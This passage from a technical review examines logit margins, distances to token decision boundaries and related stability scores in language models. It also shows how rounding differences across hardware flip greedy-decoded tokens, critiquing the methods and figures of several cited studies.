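The model never computes these logits at layer 24, so they don't show that its easiest predictions are still unsettled there. Training fitted the unembedding to the final hidden states, and an earlier layer may hold the same information in a form that the remaining layers convert. If those layers only rotated the vectors into place, a reading at layer 24 could look ambiguous even though the answer was already fixed. Brett also warns against treating the readings as a classifier inside the model, and suggests that the late layers sharpen the states into a decision. The correlation alone cannot distinguish this sharpening from a change of format.

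### How much the straight line proves

The linear law is weak evidence for the manifold theory. For any distribution of margins whose probability density $f$ is positive and finite at 0, the share of margins below a small $\varepsilon$ is about $f(0)\,\varepsilon$. The predicted slope is 1 for a surface of any dimension, so observing it does not distinguish 15 dimensions from 1,500 or show that a surface exists. The theorem also concerns volume, whereas both tests count hidden states produced by text, which may be concentrated in some parts of the surface and nearly absent from others.

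*The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri, 2026) reports that when the logits of each of ten small models were sorted from highest to lowest at each step, the logit of rank $r$ was close to $\mu - \alpha \ln r$, with $\alpha$ between about 1.4 and 1.7. Sorted independent draws from a Gaussian or exponential distribution also follow such a curve closely. So do the logits of an untrained model, but with an $\alpha$ of about 0.2, which suggests that training mainly changes the slope.

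If the logits were independent exponential draws with $\alpha = 1.5$, the gap between the two largest would follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.5. Its median would be 1.04, its 5th percentile would be 0.077, and 28% of the gaps would be below 0.5. Brett's figures are 1.03, 0.065 and 30%. The real distribution has a longer upper tail, but its lower half is nearly the same. Between margins of 0.05 and 0.5, the random gaps would give a slope of 0.94 on the logarithmic plot, well within the range that Mabrok counts as confirmation.

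The measurements rule out that training pushed hidden states away from the boundaries. If it had, few margins would be close to zero and the slope would be well above 1. Some positions in any long text will therefore have a margin small enough for a tiny disturbance to change the token.

Mabrok also hypothesizes that the vectors a model looks up for its input tokens lie on a smooth surface. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this statistically in several open models and frequently rejected it. Mabrok accepts the finding and bases the theory on the later layers, which the test did not cover.

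Both studies also measured logit margins, but neither reports the separations between token vectors, which are needed to convert margins to boundary distances. Brett reports that the lengths of the token vectors in the Qwen model vary by less than 5%, but vectors of equal length can still be close together or far apart. Two such vectors at an angle of 90 degrees are 41% further apart than two at 60 degrees, so the same margin corresponds to a 29% shorter distance to the boundary. If tokens with close logits tend to have similar vectors, as two spellings of Yes might, small margins would correspond to larger distances than a typical separation suggests.

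### Larger and instruction-tuned models

Brett sees the Qwen model's wider margins as consistent with improvement at larger scale. However, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found much the same distribution in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is smaller than three of Mabrok's six models. On Wikipedia text, 4.3% of its margins were below 0.05, 32% were below 0.5 and 25% were above 2. Much of the difference from Mabrok's models must therefore come from something other than size, such as training or how the logits were calculated.

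Margins depend more on what the model is doing than on its size. In base models tested on general text, size made little difference, with 88% of margins below 4 in a model with 350 million parameters, and 79% and 81% in two models with 7 billion. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also measured an instruction-tuned version of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, further trained on school mathematics, as it answered problems of that kind. Its median margin was 6.25 and its 5th percentile 0.375, both about six times the values for Qwen3.5-4B-Base on Wikipedia. This difference cannot be attributed to instruction tuning alone, because the text also changed, and text a model generates by following its own top choices is easy for it to predict.

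*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives indirect figures for instruction-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters. It reports how many tokens had a logit within 0.5 of the highest, including the top token itself. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average was 1.07 at steps where batching did not change the token, which were more than 99% of all steps. A step with a margin below 0.5 has a count of at least 2, so at most 7% of these steps can have had such a margin. The limit is also 7% for Qwen2.5-7B, and it is 12% for both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, which is another hint that size matters little within a family.

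Models trained to reason at length before answering seem to have small margins more often. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, found that the top two probabilities in such models were often almost equal. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, reasoning models had margins below 0.001 at 1.7 times as many steps as instruction-tuned models of the same size. Reasoning models also write much longer outputs, so a flip has more chances to occur.

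## Related stability scores and what they measure

Three recent methods use quantities similar to the logit margin or the boundary distance. The Token Constraint Bound limits how much the next-token probabilities can change. A detector of wrong answers averages the distances to many boundaries, and the Decision Potential Surface compares whole answers. None of these scores equals the boundary distance. For example, the Token Constraint Bound can be large for a hidden state that lies exactly on a boundary, where that distance is zero.

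### The Token Constraint Bound

Deyuan Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, ask how far the final hidden state can move before the list of next-token probabilities changes by more than a chosen tolerance $\tau$. (The version presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR has a different title, *How Stable is the Next Token?*)

As in the derivation of the Fisher metric, the gradient of token $i$'s log-probability is $w_i - \bar{w}$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average token vector, weighted by the probabilities. For a small disturbance $\delta$ to the hidden state, this means that

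$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i\,(w_i - \bar{w}) \cdot \delta.$$

The vectors $p_i(w_i - \bar{w})$ are the rows of the softmax Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each probability changes with each entry of the hidden state. A dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so $|\Delta p_i|$ is at most about $p_i \|w_i - \bar{w}\| \|\delta\|$. Squaring these limits and adding them over the vocabulary gives

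$$\|\Delta p\| \lesssim \|\delta\| \sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2\, \|w_i - \bar{w}\|^2}.$$

The right-hand side stays below $\tau$ as long as $\|\delta\|$ is below

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2\, \|w_i - \bar{w}\|^2}},$$

and this is the Token Constraint Bound.

The approximation is accurate only for small changes, but the experiments set the tolerance $\tau$ to 1. The largest possible change in the probabilities, from certainty about one token to certainty about another, has a length of only 1.41. A change from 99% and 1% to 49% and 51% flips the token and has a length of 0.71, so a tolerance of 1 would allow a flip even if the approximation were exact. Deyuan Liu and colleagues argue that only relative scores matter, since $\tau$ scales every score equally. If so, the score should at least rank predictions by how hard they are to flip.

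### Ties that score as stable

Suppose $n$ tokens tie with probability $1/n$ each, their vectors are perpendicular unit vectors, and all other tokens have negligible probability. Each vector's squared distance from the average is $1 - 1/n$, so the sum under the root is $(n-1)/n^2$ and the score is $\tau n / \sqrt{n-1}$. For large $n$ the score is close to $\tau\sqrt{n}$, although the boundary distance is zero for every $n$.

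The table compares such ties with predictions in which only two tokens have appreciable probability, using the same kind of vectors and $\tau = 1$.

| Probabilities | Boundary distance | Token Constraint Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens at 50% | 0 | 2.0 |
| 100 tokens at 1% | 0 | 10.1 |
| 1,000 tokens at 0.1% | 0 | 31.6 |
| 90% and 10% | 1.55 | 5.6 |
| 99% and 1% | 3.25 | 50.5 |
| 99.99% and 0.01% | 6.51 | 5,000 |

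A tie among 100 tokens scores higher than a prediction with 90% confidence, although the slightest change can alter which token ranks first. Each tied token has little probability, so changes to it are small in absolute terms, and squaring makes them smaller still. In a tie among 1,000 tokens, if half doubled their probability and the other half dropped to zero, half of the total probability would move between tokens, yet the Euclidean length of the change would be only 0.03.

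The Fisher metric avoids this problem. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the same sum with $p_i$ in place of $p_i^2$. For $n$ tied tokens the trace is $1 - 1/n$, which grows as more tokens join the tie.

For confident predictions, the Token Constraint Bound grows roughly exponentially with the logit margin, while the boundary distance grows only in proportion to the margin. The score can be high in two opposite cases, when one token has nearly all the probability or when the probability is spread almost evenly over a great many tokens.

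Both patterns appear in the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Deyuan Liu and colleagues measure the spread of a distribution by its effective vocabulary, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which equals $n$ when $n$ tokens tie. On 309 diverse prompts, the score correlated at 0.95 with the effective vocabulary and −0.40 with the logit margin. Ranking these prompts by the score would therefore tend to put narrow margins above wide ones. On 360 prompts modified to produce confident predictions, the correlation fell to 0.08 for the effective vocabulary and rose to 0.62 for the margin. The 0.62 probably understates the agreement, because this coefficient measures how well a straight line fits and the relationship is closer to an exponential.

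The paper treats the strong correlation with spread as a property of stable predictions, and itself derives the square-root growth for flat distributions. It also hypothesises that good context makes predictions more stable and so raises the score, but one of its experiments suggests the opposite. The researchers put 16 different prefixes before the same continuation and measured how far each was in meaning from a target prefix. The score rose almost linearly with that distance ($R^2 = 0.91$), so the least relevant prefixes scored highest. A flatter distribution after an irrelevant prefix would explain this.

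Another experiment tested whether the score depends on the positions of the token vectors. The researchers kept the probabilities fixed and moved the vectors of the ten strongest rivals either halfway towards the winner's vector or the same distance in the opposite direction. For 90% of prompts, the score rose when the rivals moved closer and fell when they moved away. The formula nearly guarantees this result, so the experiment checks the algebra but gives no evidence about how real predictions respond to disturbances.

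### Choosing prompts by their score

Deyuan Liu and colleagues also used the score to improve prompts. For questions that the model answered unreliably, they revised the worked examples and instructions to raise both accuracy and the score. They then tested the new prompts with paraphrases, synonyms, reordered examples and distracting sentences. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, accuracy on the original questions rose from 40% to 70%, and the lowest accuracy under these changes rose from 15% to 30%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy on the original questions rose from 35% to 65%, and the lowest accuracy rose from 10% to 45%.

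The revisions also aimed to improve accuracy, so these gains do not show that the score helped. A comparison with prompts chosen for low perplexity is more informative. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is higher for text the model assigns a lower probability per token. Choosing prompts by perplexity gave an accuracy of 70% and a worst case of 40%, while choosing them by the score and accuracy gave 72% and 65%. The logit margin might have worked as well, since its average on the unreliable MMLU questions rose from 1.5 to 4.0 with the new prompts.

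The averages for the two tests come from a table that the paper calls illustrative, and some of its figures are incompatible. For the unreliable MMLU questions, it gives an average margin of 1.5 and an average effective vocabulary of 1.01. An average margin of 1.5 would require an average effective vocabulary of at least 1.4, even if only two tokens had any probability. Taken at face value, the table is also evidence against the score, which ranks the two groups in the wrong order. Before any revision, it averaged 1,983 for the unreliable MMLU questions and only 772 for the reliable ones. The average margin ranks them correctly, at 1.5 for the unreliable questions and 4.5 for the reliable ones.

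### A wrong answer with a score of 49,450

In one GSM8K problem, Felix earns $0.25 for each branch he trims, and earned $60 from 12 trees. The task is to find the average number of branches per tree, which is 20. Given five worked examples that used algebra, the model answered correctly and the score was 8.2. Adding the irrelevant remark that Felix works seven days a week made the answer wrong and raised the score to 47. The researchers then kept the remark but replaced the worked examples with an instruction to break the problem down algebraically. The answer was wrong again, and the score was about 49,450. Only one of the eight versions they tried led to a correct answer, and it had the lowest score.

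A score of 49,450 is too large to be a distance to the nearest token boundary. In a model without biases, all logits are zero at the origin, so every token ties there and the boundary distance cannot exceed the length of the hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, which the final normalisation rescales to a length of 64 before it applies the gains. The answer with this score had a margin of 11.3, about 3.5 times the margin for the correct answer, but its score was 6,000 times as high.

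The timing of the measurement helps explain why the model can be so confident in a wrong answer. On these problems, the researchers calculated the score just before the first token of the final number, after the model had written out its reasoning. If the reasoning has arrived at a wrong number, the model can easily predict that number because it only has to repeat it. The model made the error earlier, perhaps at a step with a much smaller margin.

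The Token Constraint Bound is best suited to assessing how much a very small disturbance, such as numerical noise, can change the probabilities. With a small tolerance, the bound is somewhat conservative, because it adds up the worst case for every token although no single disturbance is usually the worst for all of them. It also accounts for the distances between token vectors, which cannot be determined from the probabilities alone. But under greedy decoding, the exact boundary distance takes about as much computation and directly measures how far the state is from a flip.

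### Boundary distance as a detector of wrong answers

Litian Liu and colleagues use distances to token boundaries to detect hallucinations, by which they mean any incorrect response. At each step $t$, their detector takes the $k$ tokens with the highest logits after the winner, calculates the distance to each one's tie with the winner, and divides by the length of the hidden state. It averages the results over the $k$ rivals and then over all $T$ steps. For a model without biases, the score is

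$$S = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{z_{\text{win}} - z_j}{\|w_{\text{win}} - w_j\|\, \|h_t\|}.$$

A low score marks the answer as suspect. The method needs no additional training and only one answer per question.

The main test used CSQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that reasoned before answering. The researchers measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. Perplexity reached 63.2%. The distance score reached 68.6% with the runner-up as the only rival, peaked at 69.2% with 1,000 rivals, and fell to 68.2% with the entire vocabulary. The researchers suggest that including distances to implausible tokens makes the score less informative, but the effect is small, and the runner-up alone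 provides nearly all of the improvement over perplexity.

The score also stayed above perplexity when the model sampled its answers, reaching 68.2% to 69.3% at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, compared with 62.1% to 63.5% for perplexity. The table gives results for further tasks. GSM8K and AQuA contain mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model and task | Perplexity | Best existing method | Winner's logit ÷ length of $h$ | Distance score |
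|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, CSQA | 63.2% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 69.6% | 74.3% | 76.3% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AQuA | 72.9% | 72.9% | 74.4% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 63.8% | 63.8% | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, CSQA | 61.9% | 68.0% | 71.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 71.5% | 76.2% | 75.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AQuA | 71.7% | 74.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% |

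The distance score beats every existing method in the comparison, including some that sample three answers and check whether they agree. But its lead over the best existing method is sometimes only one or two points, and AQuA has just 254 questions.

The fourth column gives reason to doubt that the errors are revealed by closeness to a boundary. It shows the paper's other detector, which measures how well the hidden state lines up with the winning token's vector. In a model without biases, this score is the winning token's logit divided by the length of the hidden state, so it does not depend on the other tokens' logits. Yet it does almost as well as the distance score on most tasks, and slightly better on TruthfulQA. Averaging the distance over the entire vocabulary also works, although nearly all of the boundaries included are far away. Perhaps both scores mainly detect whether the winning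 token stands out from the vocabulary as a whole.

Independent evidence supports some connection between errors and instability. In earlier work, the same group injected noise into a model's middle layers and found that wrong answers were more sensitive to it than correct ones.

### Why stable answers can be wrong

An AUROC of 69% means that in nearly a third of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the wrong answer scores higher. Some overlap is inevitable, because boundary distance depends only on the hidden state and the unembedding, while correctness also depends on facts outside the model. If a country elects a new president, a model's answer about who holds the office may become wrong while its distance to the boundary stays the same.

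Instability is often harmless. In the middle of a correct proof, a model may give "so" and "therefore" nearly equal probability. The boundary distance at that step is close to zero, but either word leads to the same result. Conversely, a model may repeat a misconception with a wide margin at every step if the misconception was common in its training data. Stability and correctness are correlated because models tend to be less certain on topics they have learned less about, but the strength of the correlation can vary between tasks.

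Averaging over steps is reasonable for detecting errors but hides the most fragile step. Suppose an answer has 100 steps, 99 with a normalised distance of 0.10 and one with a distance of zero, meaning a tie. The average is 0.099, compared with 0.10 if every step had the same distance, yet a tiny disturbance could break the tie differently and change everything after it. The smallest distance is therefore more useful than the average for judging how easily an answer changes. Litian Liu and colleagues report that their advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers often consist of only a few tokens. This would make sense if much of the signal came from averaging over long chains of reasoning.

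### Boundaries between whole answers

A single changed token may or may not matter to the user, so it is natural to look for boundaries between complete answers instead. The Decision Potential Surface by Liang and colleagues assigns each prompt $x$ the squared difference between the log-probabilities of its two most likely answers:

$$\Phi(x) = \left(\log P(y_1 \mid x) - \log P(y_2 \mid x)\right)^2.$$

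The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. A prompt lies on the decision boundary if $\Phi(x) = 0$, meaning that its two most likely answers are equally likely. If $\Phi(x) = 9$, their log-probabilities differ by 3, so the most likely answer is about 20 times as likely as the next. If every answer is a single token, $\Phi$ is the squared logit margin.

The surface describes the competition between answers, not the distance between prompts. Because prompts are discrete, a one-word edit can move a prompt from one answer's region to another's without passing through a prompt that produces an exact tie. A large $\Phi$ therefore does not show how many words someone would have to change to get a different answer.

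The most likely complete answer may also differ from the one greedy decoding produces. Suppose a model begins its answer to the chess question with Yes 60% of the time, followed by one of three equally likely explanations, and with No 40% of the time, always followed by the same explanation. Greedy decoding starts with Yes, but the No answer is the most likely complete answer at 40%, since each Yes answer has a probability of only 20%.

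This example also contradicts the paper's claim that changing the temperature preserves the order of the answers. Changing it preserves the order of the tokens at a single step, but not of longer sequences, because the temperature rescales the probabilities at each step separately. At a temperature of 0.25, each Yes answer rises to 28% and the No answer falls to 16%. The three Yes answers now tie for first place, so the prompt is now on the boundary.

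### Estimating the gap from samples

Nobody can list all possible answers, so Liang and colleagues draw $K$ answers from the model and compare the two most likely ones among them. The estimate is accurate if the sample contains the best answer and at least one other whose log-probability is within $\eta$ of the true second-best. The sampled gap then exceeds the true gap $\Delta$ by at most $\eta$. The error in $\Phi$ is therefore at most

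$$(\Delta + \eta)^2 - \Delta^2 = \eta\,(2\Delta + \eta).$$

If the best answer has probability $P_1$ and the near-second answers have a combined probability of $q$, the chance that the sample misses one or the other is at most

$$(1 - P_1)^K + (1 - q)^K.$$

With $P_1 = 1\%$ and $q = 0.5\%$, about 740 samples keep this chance below 5%.

The paper also gives error bounds that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, but their proof is flawed. It applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random draws is likely to stray from its expected value, to the largest of the draws. A maximum can behave very differently from an average, because even the most likely answer may be rare enough for the sample to miss.

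In experiments with Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers used an estimate from 20,000 samples as a stand-in for the true value. With 10,000 samples, the error was below 64 about 90% of the time. An error of 64 is substantial because $\Phi$ is a squared difference. If the true value were zero, an estimate of 64 would make the best answer look about 3,000 times as likely as the next when the two were actually tied. In a test on five small Pythia models, the error was between 65 and 106 with 750 samples and practically zero with 1,000. The reference in that test was itself an estimate, from 2,500 samples, so the near-zero error shows only that the additional samples barely changed the result. Both samples may have missed the same answers.

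Finding the best answer by sampling is much harder when answers are long. When Llama-3.1-8B could write up to about 8,000 tokens, its top answers had a mean probability of about $6 \times 10^{-13}$, even though the average token probability was 97%. At that sequence probability, finding the best answer with the same confidence as before would take about six trillion samples.

### When the two likeliest answers mean the same

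If the two most likely answers are paraphrases, crossing the boundary between them changes the wording but not the meaning. Liang and colleagues measured how much the two answers differ by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other, relative to their length. The answers differed by 15% on average for prompts with $\Phi$ below 0.1, and by 32% for all prompts with $\Phi$ below 10.

By the researchers' own definition, low values of $\Phi$ lie near the boundary, where the competing answers are most alike. Yet they describe the lowest values as the most confident and conclude that the answers differ more near the boundary. Edit distance is also a poor guide to meaning. "Chess is a sport" and "Chess is not a sport" differ by only 20%, while two explanations of the same view may share hardly any words.

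The same ambiguity affects their comparison of models before and after safety training. On harmful prompts, the trained models had broad regions with low $\Phi$, which the researchers interpret as a strong preference for refusing. But a low $\Phi$ only means that the top two answers are about equally likely. Those answers could be two differently worded refusals, regardless of which harmful continuations rank below them.

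One remedy is to discard near-duplicates before comparing the answers. The error bound for the best and near-second answers still applies if $q$ counts only the answers that pass the filter, but the filter then determines where the boundary lies. Another remedy is to group answers by meaning and add up their probabilities. Semantic entropy, one of the existing methods in Litian Liu and colleagues' comparison, groups sampled answers in a similar way and measures how widely they spread over the groups. In the chess example, grouping gives Yes 60% and No 40%, which agrees with greedy decoding and describes a boundary that matters to the user. Grouping requires a reliable way to tell whether two answers mean the same thing, and it loses the simple geometry of a single token.

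For very long answers, Liang and colleagues recommend applying the Decision Potential Surface to shorter sections or single tokens, given the text before them. For single tokens, it contains exactly the same information as the logit margin.

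## Whether small margins predict flips caused by rounding error

Small margins predict rounding flips well. When the same model processes the same prompt on different hardware, most flips occur where two tokens have nearly equal logits, and the distribution of margins gives a fair estimate of how many answers will change. Rounding error is an unusually good test of margins as a predictor because the disturbance is tiny, nobody chooses its direction, and the model, prompt and decoding rule stay the same. The result does not carry over to attacks, because an attacker chooses the direction of the disturbance.

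### How the order of addition changes a logit

A computer rounds after every addition, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the sum. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, where the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 is added second, each small number is less than half the gap and gets rounded away, so the total is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two orders give the same result.

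A logit is a sum of thousands of products, and earlier layers contain many more such sums. Graphics chips calculate parts of each sum in parallel and then combine them. How the software divides the sum depends on the type and number of chips and the number of other prompts in the batch. People who use a model through an online service normally control none of these.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the one trained to reason at length, answered a set of 500 mathematics problems. More than 90% of its answers differed between combinations in bfloat16, but only 2.2% did in 32-bit arithmetic. On 30 harder problems in bfloat16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations.

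They also give the probabilities at a step where two answers diverged. In one run, "know" had 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%, a logit margin of 0.125. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, a margin of practically zero. The difference of 0.125 between the runs equals one bfloat16 step for logits between 16 and 32.

### When a shift in the logits flips a token

Like any other disturbance, rounding flips a token exactly when a rival gains more on the winner than the gap between their logits. If $z_i$ is the winner's logit, $z_j$ is the rival's, and rounding changes them by $\Delta z_i$ and $\Delta z_j$, the condition is

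$$\Delta z_j - \Delta z_i > z_i - z_j.$$

Rounding error can shrink the top token's margin over another token by at most twice the largest change to any logit, so a margin above that limit rules out a flip. If two logits tie exactly, the software's tie-breaking rule determines which token ranks first. Chu and colleagues measured how much the logits changed in Llama-3.1-8B when they varied the batch size. The largest change among the top 50 logits had a median of 0.33 and a maximum of 0.91 on their calibration prompts, so a margin of about 1.8 would have kept the top token ahead of the other 49.

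Flips could concentrate where the rounding error is large or where the margin is small. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* compares the two explanations for TinyLlama-1.1B, a small chat model, on 100 school mathematics problems in two 16-bit formats. The distance between the two versions' hidden states at the last layer averaged 1.02 for prompts whose outputs diverged and 1.14 for prompts whose outputs agreed, so the error was no larger where tokens flipped. The margin averaged 0.039 for the prompts that diverged and 5.73 for those that agreed. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers measured the diverging prompts at the step where the outputs diverged, and answers that never diverge also contain steps with small margins.

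### How well the margin picks out the flips

Chen compared two versions of Qwen3-1.7B, with weights stored as 8-bit integers, that differed only in the kernel, the software that multiplies the matrices. Each version reproduced its own outputs exactly when Chen restarted it on eight prompts. But when the two versions wrote freely, their continuations differed on all 64 prompts in the largest test. Once two outputs have diverged, later differences may reflect the different text that each has already produced, so Chen also gave both versions the same fixed text.

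On the fixed text, the top token flipped at 769 of 16,384 positions, or 4.7%. The flip rate fell from 34% in the tenth of positions with the smallest margins to zero above a margin of about 9. That tenth therefore contained about 72% of all flips. The margin distinguished flips from stable positions with an AUROC of 0.942.

Ranking positions by flip risk is easier than predicting which will flip. Even among the tenth of positions with the smallest margins, two thirds of the tokens stayed the same. Chen converted margins into flip probabilities and tested these forecasts on new prompts. Their mean squared error was 0.0352, compared with 0.0440 for a forecast that gives every position the average flip rate, so knowing the margin reduced the error by only 20%.

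The first flip on the fixed text also did not predict where the two versions would diverge when generating new text. A model processes a fixed text in one pass but generates new text token by token, and the two modes produce different rounding errors. Switching modes with the same kernel flipped 8.6% of tokens, more than changing the kernel did. A small margin shows that a position is vulnerable, but whether it flips depends on the particular rounding errors.

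Chu and colleagues built a system called MarginGate that recalculates a step whenever the margin falls below a threshold. The recalculation uses arithmetic that does not depend on the batch size, and the system corrects the token if it differs. The table shows the smallest threshold they tested that made every output identical to the reference, and how much running time this added compared with no checking.

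| Model | Steps that flip | Threshold | Steps checked | Extra time | Extra time if every step is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.36% | 1 | 4.90% | 9.3% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48% | 4 | 18.56% | 29.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67% | 8 | 29.15% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47% | 4 | 15.05% | 23.9% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.16% | 16 | 49.50% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

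For Llama-3.1-8B, the system checks about 39 steps for every flip. Most of these checks guard against rare flips at large margins. A threshold of 0.5, which checks only 4.14% of steps, made 97.5% of the outputs identical. Making all of them identical required a threshold of 4, more than twice the 1.8 estimated from the calibration prompts, so some logit changes in the full test must have been larger than any in the calibration.

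The method works badly for the DeepSeek model. It has to check half of all steps and takes longer than checking every step, perhaps because the prototype restarts generation from an earlier point after each correction. In about 10% of this model's flips, the token that ranked first in the reference calculation was not among the top 50 in the batched one. Rounding error of the usual size could hardly move a token that far, so some of these flips probably have another cause.

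Identical outputs in the test also don't guarantee identical outputs in use, and Chu and colleagues call a small margin "a risk signal rather than an oracle". The success rates they report are all multiples of 1/120, which suggests they tested 120 outputs per model, too few to rule out a 2% failure rate. For three further datasets, they report the running time at the same thresholds but not the share of identical outputs.

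### From margins to the share of answers that change

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured both the margins and the rounding noise. They ran three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three types of Nvidia chip, using four sets of mathematics and science questions. In bfloat16, 31% to 100% of answers differed between at least two of the chips, depending on the model and the question set.

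Across 2.6 million positions, the median margin was between 4 and 19 nats (the natural-logarithm unit for logit differences). About 1% of margins were below 0.1 nats, and about one in 10,000 was below 0.001. For small $x$, the share of margins below $x$ was roughly $\rho x$, with $\rho$ between 0.06 and 0.17. Brett found the same linear relationship on Wikipedia text, but with a coefficient of 0.762, at least four times as high. This difference fits the earlier evidence that margins are wider when a model writes its own answers.

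Moving from one chip to another changed the margin by a median of 0.063 nats in bfloat16 and 0.00002 to 0.00004 nats with 32-bit arithmetic. The median margin at the first flip in an answer also shrank, from 0.125 nats in bfloat16 to between 0.00001 and 0.00007 nats with 32-bit arithmetic. This is strong evidence that flips depend on the size of the margin relative to the rounding noise.

Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a simple model. Let $g$ be the margin at a step and $\Delta$ the change that rounding makes to it. A flip requires a change larger than the margin, and it must favour the rival. Half of all changes favour the winner instead, so the probability of a flip at one step is

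$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[P(g < |\Delta|)\big],$$

where the average is over the sizes of the changes. The probability that an answer of $L$ tokens contains at least one flip is then

$$1 - (1 - p)^L.$$

Even a small flip rate per token can affect a large share of long answers. If the probability $p$ of a flip at each token is 0.0001, an answer of 500 tokens has a 5% chance of containing a flip, and one of 5,000 tokens has a 39% chance.

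Under the linear law, the share of margins below $|\Delta|$ is about $\rho|\Delta|$, which makes $p$ easy to estimate. With $\rho = 0.1$ and a typical change of 0.063, $p$ is about 0.3%, and half of all answers would contain a flip within 220 tokens. Among the answers that diverged in the experiments, the first flip came after 65 to 208 tokens on average. For 32-bit arithmetic, a change of 0.00002 gives a $p$ of one in a million, or a 0.5% chance of a flip in 5,000 tokens. The highest rate that Cooper and colleagues measured with 32-bit arithmetic was 0.51%. The close agreement is partly luck, because the inputs to the estimate are rough.

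Their own calculation used the full distributions of margins and changes. Across 18 combinations of model, question set and arithmetic, the median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5. This is limited evidence of accuracy because 12 of the 18 combinations used bfloat16, and when 67% of answers diverge, even a prediction of 100% is only 1.5 times too high. The calculation also treats steps as independent. If small margins are concentrated in certain answers, those answers may contain several flips while others contain none, so the calculation will overestimate the share of answers affected.

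The linear law also means that greater precision never makes flips impossible. Reducing the noise tenfold reduces flips tenfold, but some margins are still smaller than the remaining noise. Cooper and colleagues therefore fixed the order of the additions in most of the calculation so that all three chips would round identically. Only one answer still differed, and at the token where it diverged, the top two candidates tied exactly on one chip and were 0.0000038 nats apart on the other two.

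### How one flip changes the rest of an answer

Each new token becomes part of the input, so after a flip the two versions continue from different texts, and those texts differ by far more than a rounding error.

Chu and colleagues showed that the flip itself causes the later differences. They compared the vectors a model stores for each processed token in a batched run with those in the reference run. The difference did not grow from token to token before the first flip. At the flip, it jumped by a factor of at least 41 in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Correcting the token and its stored vectors only at the flips restored the entire output, with about one correction per answer.

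How much a flip matters to the user depends on the task, because one changed digit can spoil a calculation, while two programs can use different variable names and still do the same thing. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* also tested Qwen2.5-3B on 100 school mathematics problems in the two 16-bit formats. The model scored 27% in one and 28% in the other, but it solved 19 of the problems in only one format. When the same model wrote programs, only 26.2% of the pairs of outputs were identical, but 97.6% of the pairs had the same result when run.

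### Why the result does not extend to attacks

Suppose a disturbance $\delta$ of length $r$ reaches the final hidden state. It changes the gap between tokens $i$ and $j$ by

$$(w_i - w_j) \cdot \delta = \|w_i - w_j\|\, r \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\delta$ and the difference of the token vectors. An attacker who controls the direction makes the cosine 1 or −1, whichever closes the gap. For a random direction in $d$ dimensions, the typical size of the cosine is $1/\sqrt{d}$, because the squares of a vector's cosines with $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1.

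With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a random disturbance changes a given gap about 1/64 as much as the worst disturbance of the same length. If the gap is 2 and the token vectors are 1 apart, the boundary is at a distance of 2. The worst disturbance of length 2 reaches it, but a random one typically changes the gap by only 0.03.

If the typical change of 0.063 nats between chips came entirely from a random disturbance to a hidden state of this size, an aimed disturbance of the same length would change the gap by about 4 nats. That is as large as the lowest median margin that Cooper and colleagues measured. This calculation is only an illustration, because some of the rounding error arises in the unembedding step itself, but the same factor applies there. As *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* notes, the errors in a sum of $d$ products typically add up to about $\sqrt{d}$ times a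 single error, but to $d$ times if they all have the same sign.

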